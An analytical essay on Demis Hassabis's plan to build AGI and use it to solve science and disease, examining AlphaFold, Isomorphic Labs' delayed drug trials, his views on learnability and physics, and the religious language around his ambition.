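# Demis Hassabis's plan to "solve intelligence, then everything else"

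## The founding plan of 2010 and what Hassabis means by it

Demis Hassabis is a British computer scientist and neuroscientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010. He pitched investors a two-step plan: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. The first step means building artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, including the ability to invent new theories. The second means, above all, answering the big open questions of science and curing disease. Hassabis presents the plan as a scientific programme, but others have seen it as something like a religion or singularitarianism, the belief that machine intelligence will transform human life beyond what anyone can foresee and that people should work towards that transformation.

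Hassabis came to the plan through games. At 13 he was the second-best chess player in the world for his age, according to *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's profile for the magazine *1843*. He programmed the hit video game Theme Park and ran his own studio from 1998 to 2005. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he showed that people with amnesia also have trouble imagining new experiences. He founded DeepMind with Shane Legg, whom he had met at the university, and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend since his schooldays. They raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from the investor Peter Thiel, and Google bought the company for $600 million in January 2014.

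On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet drug discovery company he founded to build on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs DeepMind day to day and reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that the move would free Hassabis to think about AGI, which Hassabis felt was "close at hand". In *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Nolan (2026) gave a less flattering but compatible account, reporting that Google's next flagship model was months late and that several senior researchers had left, including John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold with Hassabis.

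### The motto and its dates

Hassabis gave his fullest explanation of the motto in an interview at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June. He said he presented the two steps to British venture capitalists in 2010 as the actual business plan. "And people were quite confused," he said. "But we really meant it."

There is less evidence from the time. Hodson writes that the mission statement was the same at the founding as in 2019, but quotes no document from 2010, and Hassabis declined to speak to him. The oldest wording with a firm date is in a copy of DeepMind's *Who We Are* page archived in October 2014, which gives the mission as just "Solve Intelligence", the first half of the motto. (The page also dates the founding to 2011, while Hodson gives 15 November 2010.) The second half appears in 2015, when IBTimes UK reported a talk by Hassabis at a Google event and wrote that DeepMind's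 primary mission was to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else". A May post by 33rd Square (2015) appears to describe the same talk, so the full motto is at least as old as spring 2015. Its use in 2010 rests on Hodson's report and on Hassabis's own memory, which there is no particular reason to doubt.

Hassabis told the Stanford audience that the founders used "solve intelligence" to mean building AGI and ideally also learning what intelligence is along the way, with consciousness, creativity and dreaming among the puzzles. He used "everything else" to mean science and medicine: "the big questions in science, all of them." His earlier description was slightly broader. Hodson quotes him telling the Observer that AGI would master cancer and climate change, but also "macro-economics [and] financial systems". Science was already a central aim, though. 33rd Square reported his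 hope that solving intelligence would help with the problems of physics, and his name for the machines that would do it, "AI Scientists".

In a lecture recorded by the University of Oxford (2016), Hassabis granted that the plan's second step might seem "quite fantastical" but said that it "naturally follows on" from the first. His reason is that people can apply a general system, one that learns anything, to any problem. But by his own account human minds are also general, and humans have not settled what time is. Generality lets a system work on a question but does not ensure that it finds an answer. For the second step to follow, AGI would also have to be faster than human scientists, far more numerous, or better.

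### AI as the "ultimate tool"

Hassabis stresses speed when he explains why he built AI instead of becoming a physicist. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the journal Daedalus with the Google executive James Manyika, begins with the questions that obsessed Hassabis as a child, such as what time is, what gravity is, and how gravity fits with the quantum world. Physicists have made little progress on some of these in more than fifty years, he says. At Stanford he added that there were too many such questions for one person to take on in a lifetime, so the sensible course was to build a tool that would help the best experts in every field go faster.

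The plan is a good bet if progress has been slow because of a lack of thinking. Hassabis blames the slow progress at least partly on the complexity of the questions. Research on gravity and quantum theory faces another obstacle, because rival theories tend to differ at energies far beyond the reach of any particle accelerator. An AI that could theorize tirelessly would not remove that obstacle, though it might devise a cheaper experiment.

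His own rules for choosing problems point to a second difficulty. The slides of his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, list what makes a problem suitable for AI:

- a huge space of possible answers;
- a clear measure of success to optimise;
- plenty of data, or an accurate simulator to generate it.

The board game Go has all of these. There are about 10^170 possible positions, a player wins or loses, and a program can generate unlimited games by playing itself. Protein structure has them too. A typical protein could take some 10^300 shapes, it tends to fold into the one with the least free energy, and biologists had already determined about 170,000 structures by experiment. The question of what time is has none of them in any obvious form. For example, nobody can write down the score that a theory of time should maximise. AlphaFold's success is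 therefore good evidence that AI is useful on problems somebody has already formulated in these terms, and weaker evidence that it can answer the questions that drew Hassabis to the subject. To answer those, the plan needs a machine that can also formulate the problem.

He thinks AI can do useful work before such a machine exists. He said at Stanford that, given a free hand, he would have built AGI more slowly, in a research centre like the physics laboratory CERN, and used that work to develop specialised systems for medicine and science in the meantime. Chatbots and the commercial race they set off put an end to that.

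### Information and the limits of ordinary computers

In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis also conjectured that any pattern in nature can be "efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm". A "classical" algorithm runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one. He has said that a Nobel lecture is supposed to be a little provocative, but he has continued to argue for the conjecture. He did so in Cambridge in 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI*, and at Davos, where he told Kantrowitz why he believes information underpins the universe (*Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*).

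Hassabis gives the longest version of the reasoning in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, from 2025. He starts from the fact that most things in nature have lasted. Evolution has shaped living things, weather has shaped mountains, and the orbits we see are the ones that remained stable. He calls this "survival of the stablest". Things that have come through such a process are not random, so they should have some regularity much simpler than the full list of forms they might have taken.

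A neural network can learn that regularity from examples. The learning takes an enormous amount of computing, but it happens before the search, which the network can then steer towards the few plausible answers. Hassabis says such a search runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows as some fixed power of the problem's size rather than exponentially. This is how DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, found strong moves and how AlphaFold finds protein shapes.

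Hassabis extrapolates that if an ordinary computer can model proteins, it could perhaps model most natural systems. He says in Daedalus that this would support his idea that physics should treat information as more basic than matter or energy. He suspects that physicists may eventually find a simpler description underneath quantum theory, one that a classical system could model.

He acknowledges limits to the idea. Factoring large numbers may have no pattern to learn, in which case it would require brute force or a quantum computer. Chaotic systems, where a tiny difference at the start can grow into a large one, could also be hard. According to the Nobel slide, the consequences for physics follow only if classical systems can model certain quantum systems.

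The early steps are claims about which systems a network can learn. Anyone can test them one system at a time, and they have held up well so far. The last step is weaker, because a system can follow classical equations without being made of classical parts. A planet's orbit, one of Hassabis's own examples, follows classical equations very accurately, but nobody concludes from this that the planet's atoms are classical. Large things often behave simply whatever they are made of. Hassabis relies on this when he talks about simulating a cell, where he hopes to model whole proteins and leave out the atoms. AlphaFold learned from proteins that had already folded in nature, whose structures biologists had spent decades measuring, rather than working out the quantum mechanics of folding from scratch.

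Classical computers can already simulate small quantum systems exactly, though the computation required multiplies with every particle added. An efficient method for simulating larger systems would be a major discovery about computation, but it would not make the particles classical. The simulation would predict the correlations between entangled particles, and the particles themselves would still show correlations that no local classical theory can reproduce.

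AlphaFold's success likewise does not help settle whether P equals NP, a question Hassabis often raises. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. He suspects the two are different, but thinks that heavy computing in advance may complicate the question. Theorists already model help prepared in advance with a class called P/poly, and Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that P/poly could contain all of NP only if much of the accepted structure of complexity theory collapsed. In any case, P and NP concern exact answers to every instance of a problem, including the hardest, while AlphaFold gives approximate answers for proteins, which evolution has selected partly because they fold reliably.

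The conjecture combines two claims. The first, that nature is mostly learnable, is bold, useful and open to refutation. The second is that reality consists of information. The physicist John Wheeler defended a version of this in 1989 under the slogan "it from bit". The second claim may be right, but the first could be true even if it is not.

### AGI and the general relativity test

Hassabis sets a high standard for AGI. *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2024) calls for a system that can do "almost any cognitive task at a human level". In *Daedalus* he sets a stricter standard, all the capabilities of the human mind, because the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. Such a system would have to be consistent, without silly failures amid brilliant work. He told Fridman that one could test it on tens of thousands of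 cognitive tasks, then give a few hundred of the world's leading experts a month or two to find an obvious flaw.

It would also have to be inventive, and he proposes a test for this from the history of physics. He would train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein arrived at in 1915. "For now, the answer is clearly no," he says in Daedalus. On the podcast, he set the cutoff at 1900 and required the system to find special relativity as well.

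Those ten years matter a good deal because by 1910 Einstein had published special relativity and the insight that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into a single geometry. The mathematics of curved spaces also existed, and astronomers knew of the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit that general relativity would account for. A system with the later cutoff could build on Einstein's unfinished work, while one with the earlier cutoff would first have to recognize that something was wrong with the accepted understanding of space and time.

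The test has practical problems too. The text that survives from before 1910 is a small fraction of what a modern model trains on, so the system might fail only because it had too little to read. A later document with the wrong date could also slip into the training data and lead the system to the answer. The prompt could help as well, since an examiner who asks for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity has already done part of Einstein's work.

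That last problem involves what Hassabis thinks is the hardest part of science, asking the right question. He told Fridman that a good conjecture splits the space of hypotheses in two, so that researchers learn something important whichever way it turns out. It also has to be testable with the technology of the day, and finding one takes taste. In 2025 he thought AI might "eventually" solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. He thought coming up with a problem of that quality was far harder, and his example in Daedalus was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

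AI has since begun to settle well-known open problems. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane that month. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (July 2026) thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the counterexample. Neither conjecture was a Millennium Prize problem, but both had been open for decades.

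Hassabis ranked posing conjectures above resolving them, and that ranking has held up rather well. Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture in 1939, Erdős posed his conjecture in 1946, and AI refuted both. This fits Hassabis's expectation that AI would learn to resolve conjectures before it learned to pose them. These results don't prove that posing is harder, because AI companies went after famous open problems and had much less reason to ask their models for new ones, which also take longer to judge. The two abilities also overlap, because a long proof contains many intermediate statements that somebody had to guess before proving them. A system that guesses well is already doing a little of what Hassabis says is missing.

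His account of how scientists will work with AI is harder to reconcile with his timetable. In Daedalus he says that AI will be a tool for "the next decade or so". Human experts will supply the conjectures and work ten or a hundred times faster, and the systems might become "more like collaborators" later. Yet at Stanford he predicted AGI in 2030, give or take a year, and AGI by his definition produces its own conjectures. If both are right, scientists in the early 2030s would be using AI as a tool even though it could do the most creative part of their job. He may partly resolve this by regarding "tool" as a design choice. He told the Stanford students that he wants the first AGI systems to be intelligent tools, and would let society decide later whether to build anything that seems conscious. But a machine could be a collaborator without being conscious, and in 2015 he was calling such machines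 scientists.

### Prediction and understanding

If the purpose of the tool is to understand the universe, it matters whether a machine that predicts well helps anyone understand. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Nature, 2024), by the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett, argues that AI may lead scientists to produce more but understand less. Scientists who rely on AI can come to believe they understand more than they do, and whole fields can drift towards the questions that suit the tools.

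Hassabis partly answered this when he told Fridman that predicting the next frames coherently, as Google's video-generating model Veo 3 does, "is a form of understanding". He meant something like a child's sense of how liquids and light behave, not a deep philosophical understanding or a physicist's grasp of the equations. That is a reasonable claim about the model, but Messeri and Crockett were worried about the scientists' understanding. Hassabis also said there may be a simple structure in such systems "if we actually fully understood what's going on under the hood", which concedes that people do not yet have that understanding.

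His analogy from chess is a better answer. Garry Kasparov might play a move that Hassabis could never have found, but Kasparov could explain afterwards why it was good. Hassabis counts the ability to explain things simply as part of intelligence. By that standard, an AGI that gave correct answers without reasons would fall short. This meets the objection in principle, but Hassabis is making a promise about future systems. AlphaFold gives a shape and a confidence score without explaining its prediction.

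Mathematicians raised the same issue about their own subject in September 2026. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Hassabis makes a similar distinction in *Daedalus* between solving conjectures and finding deeper patterns in mathematics, and says the second would need another kind of system.

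A Guardian reviewer dismissed Hassabis's views on the nature of reality. The best defence in his own statements is that he presents these views modestly. He suspects there is a simpler description beneath quantum theory, and questions "whether our current understanding of quantum systems is the whole story". That doubt is common among physicists, who have yet to reconcile quantum theory with gravity. He also told Fridman that he was working with a few colleagues in his spare time on whether there should be a new class of problems for those in nature that neural networks can solve. That would turn the claim about learnability into mathematics that others could check. He offers nothing comparable for the claim that information comes before matter and energy, and in these interviews he names no experiment that would come out differently if that claim were false.

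## AlphaFold and the promise to cure disease

AlphaFold is the best evidence that the second step of the plan can work. DeepMind used AI to solve a scientific problem that had been open for fifty years, and Hassabis's promise to cure disease rests largely on that success.

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living things, from contracting muscles to firing neurons. Each one is a chain of molecules called amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from a gene fairly cheaply, but measuring the shape could take years of work with X-rays or electron microscopes. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen, who won a Nobel Prize in 1972, argued that the order alone should determine the shape, so in principle biologists could calculate the shape from the order. For decades nobody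 could do this reliably. An average protein has about 10^300 possible shapes, and checking them one by one would take longer than the age of the universe.

### How AlphaFold predicts a shape

AlphaFold 2, the version from 2020, relies on evolutionary evidence. It starts by collecting similar sequences from other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change to one often spoils the fit unless the other changes too. Positions that have changed together during evolution are therefore probably close to each other.

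A neural network then works on two tables. One holds the related sequences, and the other holds estimates of where each position in the chain sits relative to every other. The network repeatedly uses each table to update the other. It also learns to keep the estimates consistent with simple geometry: if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. A final stage turns these estimates into coordinates for the atoms. The program runs its answer through the network a few more times to refine it and attaches a confidence score to each part of the structure.

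DeepMind trained the network on protein structures that structural biologists had deposited in a public archive, about 150,000 by Hassabis's usual count. This is a very small dataset for machine learning. According to McDowell, Hassabis said at Stanford that most people had expected to wait another ten or twenty years for enough data and the right algorithms. DeepMind supplemented this data with the network's own most confident predictions.

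AlphaFold 2 was tested in 2020 at CASP, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters have measured but not yet published, so the network could not have memorised the answers. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and researchers treat about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. In a 2021 paper in Nature, Jumper and colleagues reported a typical error of about one ångström along the protein's backbone, which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a typical error of nearly three ångströms.

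DeepMind then spent about a year predicting the shapes of all 200 million known proteins, and put them in a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. More than three million researchers in 190 countries have used it. Some work on diseases that drug companies neglect because the patients are poor, and they can now start from a predicted structure instead of spending years measuring one. Hassabis told an audience at the University of Cambridge that the project was like "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". That figure assumes about five years for each protein, including the many that no student would have studied, so it is better read as an estimate of how long the work would have taken by experiment than of how much time researchers saved.

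Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. The other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington, who designs proteins that do not exist in nature. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis presented AlphaFold as one example of a general method, then turned to his conjecture that nature is learnable. In Cambridge the following year, he described AGI as potentially "the ultimate general purpose tool to understand the universe".

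*DeepMind delusion* (2026), a review in The Critic, complains that the number of proteins discovered by AlphaFold is "so far zero". This misunderstands AlphaFold's purpose, which is to predict the shapes of proteins whose sequences biologists already have. They find new proteins mostly by sequencing genes. A fairer complaint would be about medicines, because developing a drug takes much more than knowing a protein's shape.

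### Why folding was tractable and drug failure is not

Protein folding meets all three of Hassabis's conditions for a problem that suits AI: a vast space of combinations, enough data or a good simulator, and a clear objective. The training objective was even simpler than minimising free energy, because the network only had to match the shapes biologists had measured. The network could make millions of attempts, and a computer could score each one immediately.

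Drug design partly meets the conditions. Hassabis said at a Royal Society event (*AI and science with Demis Hassabis*, 2026) that there are around 10^50 possible compounds, and that Isomorphic is building half a dozen more systems like AlphaFold to search them. These systems are meant to predict properties such as a compound's toxicity and how the body absorbs it and breaks it down. Chemists can measure many of these properties in a laboratory, so the systems have data to learn from and measurable properties to optimise.

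Whether the drug then helps a patient is a different kind of problem. Merck's Alzheimer's drug verubecestat, for example, blocks an enzyme that helps produce amyloid, the protein fragment that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. Biologists had known the enzyme's structure since 2000, and chemists used that structure to design a molecule that fitted. As intended, the drug cut the amount of new amyloid in patients' spinal fluid by well over half. But the patients did not improve, and Merck stopped its two large trials in 2017 and 2018. In one trial, people on the drug did slightly worse on some tests of thinking than people on a placebo.

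A better prediction of the enzyme's shape would not have helped. The space of possible compounds was vast, as the first condition requires, but the other two conditions were not met. The real objective was to slow a patient's decline, which nobody can calculate from a molecule, so the chemists had to aim at a substitute, lowering amyloid. Each trial took years and well over a thousand patients to produce one result on the real objective, and there is no simulator of a human brain that could generate more data.

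### What Hassabis has promised

Hassabis made his best-known claim about disease on the CBS programme 60 Minutes in April 2025. According to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, he said it takes on average "10 years and billions of dollars to design just one drug", and that AI could perhaps cut the time to months or even weeks. Fanatical Futurist (2025) also quotes him as saying "One day maybe we can cure all diseases with the help of AI" and, when the interviewer asked about the end of disease, "I think that's within reach. Maybe within the next decade or so."

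The ten years in that argument cover more than designing a drug. In an interview for Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis more accurately described them as the time from understanding a target to having a drug ready for the market. That includes human trials, which usually take more than half of the time. Designing a molecule in weeks would be a great achievement, but developing the drug would still take most of the decade.

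His later statements are more careful about dates. In May 2026 he told Google's developer conference that the company hoped to transform drug discovery "with the goal of one day solving all disease", as Song quotes him in *‘Solve all diseases,’ you say?* The same week, at Stanford, he said the field had to "stop talking in the hypothetical about curing cancer and actually cure cancer", and that there should be twenty AlphaFolds by now. *Cure all disease* (2026) quotes his August letter to staff, in which he wrote that it was time for AI "to prove its unequivocal value to the world" by helping to cure diseases like cancer.

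Taken literally, the 2025 claim that the end of disease is "within reach" fails on scale alone. Doctors recognise several thousand rare diseases, and most have no approved treatment. The US regulator approves around fifty new drugs a year, but many are for conditions that already have a treatment, and few are cures. More charitably, "within reach" might mean that by 2035 scientists will have tools good enough to attack any disease, with the cures to follow. That is a reasonable hope, though most viewers would not have understood the end of disease that way.

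In *We've promised to cure all disease for decades*, a scientist about to retire from the Regeneron Genetics Center objects to this way of talking. When the centre opened in 2014, it said it would use human genetics to help define disease targets and improve drug development. The scientist calls these "verbs you can audit." Hassabis has also set some goals that can be checked, and the most important was a date for the first trial.

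### Isomorphic Labs and its first trial

Isomorphic Labs, founded in 2021, worked with Google DeepMind to build AlphaFold 2's successor, AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including possible drugs. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs described a newer system, IsoDDE, that also estimates how tightly a compound will bind. The company said IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of where a molecule attaches to a protein. *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that IsoDDE was right about half the time on the structures least like its training data, against about a quarter for AlphaFold 3, and that the gap was smaller on familiar structures. This is real progress on a problem chemists care about, but IsoDDE was still wrong on about half of the least familiar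 cases, where a prediction would be most useful.

The company has easily attracted partners and money. Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson have all signed research agreements, and Novartis expanded its agreement after a year. Hassabis told Fortune in early 2026 that Isomorphic had about 17 drug programmes under way and planned to reach hundreds. On 17 November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced another $5 billion of investment, which took the total to about $7.7 billion.

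AlphaFold has been slower to reach patients. In January 2025 Hassabis told a panel at Davos that he hoped to have "some AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year", adding "That's the plan", according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepMind's Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year* (2025). At Davos a year later, he moved the date to the end of 2026 (Reuters, *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*, 2026). He has since told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" in 2025 and meant pre-clinical trials, which test a drug in the laboratory and in animals (Quartz, 2026). That is possible, but it would have been natural for him to mean clinical trials, and in July 2025 Fortune (2025) still reported that Isomorphic Labs was preparing to test drugs in people.

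As of mid-November 2026, Isomorphic had not moved any drug into clinical trials, according to pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026). The company's announcement that week reported good pre-clinical results but did not name the first drug or give a date. A delay of a year or two is ordinary in drug development and is little evidence of whether the drugs will work, but it does matter for the promise of 2025. Human trials typically last six to eight years, so a drug that entered them in early 2027 would reach the market between 2033 and 2035. Some cancer drugs have taken under four years, but they were exceptions, and Isomorphic would be doing well to have a handful of approved medicines by the time Hassabis thought disease might end.

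### Where the time goes

Since AlphaFold appeared, drug researchers have objected that a missing protein structure is seldom what holds a project up. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe made this argument in Chemistry World in 2022, in *Why AlphaFold won't revolutionise drug discovery*. Drugs fail in trials because researchers picked the wrong target or because the drug is harmful, and a structure does not reveal either problem. Hassabis largely agrees. He told Fortune that knowing the structure is "only one small part of that whole process" and that only about 10% of drugs succeed, which is why Isomorphic is building systems for the rest of the process.

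Early results suggest that AI helps with some of this. Dubach points to the first systematic study of AI-discovered drugs in human trials, published by Jayatunga and colleagues in 2024. In phase I, which mainly tests safety, 80% to 90% of the drugs succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase II, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, much the same as for other drugs. If the drugs succeeded in the last stage at the usual rate, nearly one in five of those entering trials would reach patients, roughly twice the usual share. The sample was small, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI had become good at making molecules with the basic properties of a safe drug, but not yet at choosing what they should act on.

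The most advanced drug of this kind is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, which treats a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to pick the target and to design the molecule, and had a candidate by early 2021 after about eighteen months. Human studies began late that year, and the results of a phase IIa trial, a small test of safety and early signs of benefit, appeared in Nature Medicine in June 2025. The 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks. Those on the highest dose gained a little lung capacity on average, while those on the placebo lost a little. By the time these results were published, human testing had taken about three and a half years, more than twice as long as the AI-assisted design, and the drug still needed larger and longer trials. Lung scarring progresses slowly, so it takes a long trial to show that a drug slows it further.

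Laboratory research has a milder version of the same problem. In *AI and science with Demis Hassabis*, the geneticist Paul Nurse, who advises Isomorphic, said that machine learning lets his lab analyse images in minutes instead of days, but that most of the time in a wet lab still goes on moving small volumes of liquid. Nurse would like robots to take that over, though they can't shorten the months for which patients have to take a drug before anyone knows whether it works.

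Hassabis also hopes cheaper drugs will help the poor. He said at Stanford that if AI cuts the cost of a drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less, Isomorphic could develop cures for neglected diseases without needing a return. But much of the usual cost comes from trials and the drugs that fail in them, and designing drugs faster does little to reduce it. To save as much as Hassabis wants, Isomorphic would need fewer drugs to fail, which again depends on choosing the right target.

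### Whether curing disease takes AGI

AlphaFold shows that AI can transform a branch of science. It is much weaker evidence for building AGI first and then using it on everything else, because DeepMind built AlphaFold without AGI. Hassabis has been open about this. He called such systems "bespoke models" at Davos in 2025, according to SCI's *AI designed drugs in trials this year, says Google DeepMind chief*, and he called AlphaFold a "specialized hybrid system" at Stanford.

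Hassabis concedes still more when he describes the slower, CERN-like path to AGI he says he would have preferred. He said at Stanford that AGI might then have arrived ten years later, but that nobody would have had to wait for the benefits, because specialised systems would have been curing diseases along the way. If so, sick people have little to lose from a slower approach to AGI. They might even gain if some of the talent and computing power that now goes into chatbots went into medicine. Hassabis can reply that the race has taken this choice away from him, and that products pay for the science. Those reasons explain why Google DeepMind builds what it does, but they concern competition and money, not what medicine needs.

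Research aimed at AGI helped produce AlphaFold. DeepMind started the project as soon as its team returned from AlphaGo's match in Seoul, and it carried over the idea of guiding a search with a neural network. Trying to build general systems can therefore produce useful specialised ones, which is a good reason to fund such research even if nobody ever reaches AGI.

The better argument for generality comes from the problems AlphaFold's methods do not fit. Merck had an excellent molecule but lacked a good reason to doubt that lowering amyloid would help people who were already ill. No specialised system would have supplied one, because each answers only the question its designers set. In Hassabis and Manyika, Hassabis calls asking the right question the hardest part of science, and it may also be the most valuable part in medicine. In 2024 Minikel and colleagues reported in Nature that drugs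 were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics supported the choice of target. Researchers got that advantage without AGI, but it shows how much there is to gain from choosing better targets.

Choosing well means weighing evidence from genetics, animal studies, old trials and patients' records against each other. Nurse told the Royal Society audience that biologists have collected much of their data in inconsistent ways and need methods for connecting the different kinds. A system that could read all this data and reason about it like a good scientist would be more useful than another AlphaFold. It might also build other systems like AlphaFold, each of which now takes a team of specialists years to develop. Isomorphic already seems to be moving in this direction, since its November announcement describes AI agents that "reason over highly complex biological systems" alongside its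 predictive models. Those agents fall well short of AGI, so it is unclear how much generality the work requires.

Even an AGI that always asked the right question would have to wait to see how patients responded, unless it could simulate them. Hassabis has wanted for more than twenty years to build a virtual cell that would let scientists run most of their experiments on a computer. He would start with a single pathway, then a yeast cell, and eventually a whole organism. He and Nurse have been discussing the idea for about thirty years. "We haven't got very far, but we will do soon," Nurse said. A simulator that reliably predicted how a patient would respond would give drug development the data and the objective it lacks, making it the kind of problem AlphaFold solved. Researchers would first have to check the simulator's predictions against results from real patients in trials.

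## Whether the ambition is religious

Hassabis offers other people cures for disease, but when he explains why he himself wants AGI, he talks about understanding the universe, sometimes in religious language. Most of the religious remarks come from *The Infinity Machine*, a biography by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby published in March 2026. Mallaby talked with him for more than thirty hours in a north London pub, according to Keen On's *The Many Faces of AI*, the notes to a podcast about the book. Mallaby and one of DeepMind's early investors use stronger religious language than Hassabis does, so it is important to distinguish their words from his.

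### Hassabis's words and other people's

The Chip Letter's *The Infinity Man*, a review of the biography, quotes Hassabis at the greatest length. He calls himself "first and foremost a scientist" whose goal is to understand nature. He then says, hedging both times, that "doing science is, sort of, like reading the mind of God" and that understanding the deep mystery of the universe is "my religion, kind of". He asks why humans should be able to understand the world at all, and answers, "I think there is a reason." He finds it just as odd that a computer, made only of sand and copper, can beat a Go master.

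A review in the magazine UnHerd quotes two more remarks from Mallaby's book, that science is "a spiritual endeavor" for Hassabis and that humanism, spiritualism and science "all go together" in his world. He had used somewhat similar language before the book. In Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023), he called DeepMind's new headquarters, where meeting rooms are named after famous scientists and philosophers, a "cathedral to knowledge".

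The phrase "God's algorithm" comes from David Gammon, a financier who considered backing DeepMind when hardly anyone else would. In the podcast interview *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, Ferriss (2026) read aloud Gammon's remark from the book that "there's a deeply religious aspect to AGI." Gammon was explaining his own interest.

The grandest language comes from Mallaby, who writes that Hassabis wants a machine to hold a place in the cosmos "that religious believers once ascribed to an all-powerful divinity" (quoted in Knowles 2026, *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, the Spectator's review). Mallaby also tells the founding of OpenAI, DeepMind's rival, as the Fall, with a serpent in the garden. But in an interview with UX Magazine, he gave a technical explanation of the book's title. He calls a machine that learns from examples an infinity machine because it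 needs a great many of them, ideally an infinite number.

A striking statement by Hassabis has been reported in two versions. In the one Knowles quotes, Hassabis sits at his desk at two in the morning and feels that reality is "staring at me, screaming at me", trying to tell him something. Mallaby, speaking from memory, gave Ferriss a longer version, in which understanding nature means understanding "the intelligence that might have created nature" and so coming closer to what Hassabis would call God. UnHerd's reviewer also reports the idea of coming closer to God, so that part is probably in the book. The reference to a creating intelligence could be Mallaby's paraphrase, so it would be unwise to infer Hassabis's theology from it.

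### The God of Spinoza and Einstein

Mallaby told UX Magazine that Hassabis loves to quote Kant and Spinoza, and Keen On calls him "a Spinozan". Baruch Spinoza, a seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, argued in his *Ethics* that only one thing exists in its own right. It is infinite, and he called it "God, or Nature". Everything else, including people, exists within it and follows from it as strictly as a theorem follows in geometry. This God has no plans and does not answer prayers. Spinoza wrote that those who love God cannot try to make God love them in return. The love he meant is the joy of understanding how things come about.

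In 1929 a New York rabbi, Herbert Goldstein, cabled Einstein to ask whether he believed in God. Einstein replied that he believed in Spinoza's God, who is revealed in the lawful harmony of the world, and not in a God who concerns himself with what human beings do. In 1936 he wrote that the eternal mystery of the world is its comprehensibility, and Hassabis told Mallaby nearly the same thing. The phrase "the mind of God" is also common among physicists. Stephen Hawking, an atheist, ended *A Brief History of Time* with it.

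Keen On also mistakenly describes Spinoza's God as the universe's "master watchmaker". That image suits the deists, who thought a creator outside the world had designed it and then left it to run. Spinoza denied that nature has a designer or a purpose. Hassabis's "I think there is a reason" could mean that everything has a cause that explains it, as Spinoza thought. But if he means that some intelligence arranged for the world to be understandable, he is closer to the deists. His published remarks don't make clear which he means.

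On both views, revering God is quite different from building one. Nobody could build Spinoza's God, because it is already everything there is, and a superintelligence would be only a part of nature, subject to its laws. Nobody could build the deists' creator either, because it came before the world. A machine could only help people understand something greater than itself. Hassabis drew this distinction in an April 2026 interview with The Economist, where he rejected the comparison with "building God" and likened AI to a telescope or a microscope.

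The telescope is a good comparison for AlphaFold and a weaker one for AGI. Galileo saw moons around Jupiter through his telescope and worked out what they meant himself. AGI, as Hassabis defines it, would work that out too. This is a particular problem for a follower of Spinoza, because Spinoza held that people come closer to God by understanding things themselves. Someone who received a correct theory of time from a machine but could not follow it would be no closer. Hassabis's religious motive therefore gives him another reason to insist, as he does with his example of Kasparov's chess moves, that an intelligent system should be able to explain itself.

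### How the reviewers read him

UnHerd's reviewer sees in Hassabis "a quasi-religious calling to unlock the secrets of life" and treats it as part of a persona. The reviewer compares this persona to Holbein's portrait of Thomas Cromwell, the minister who broke up England's monasteries, with a prayer book in front of him. The review argues that leaders who are about to upset people's lives make a show of respect for what those people hold dear, as Cromwell did with God and the heads of AI companies do with humanity.

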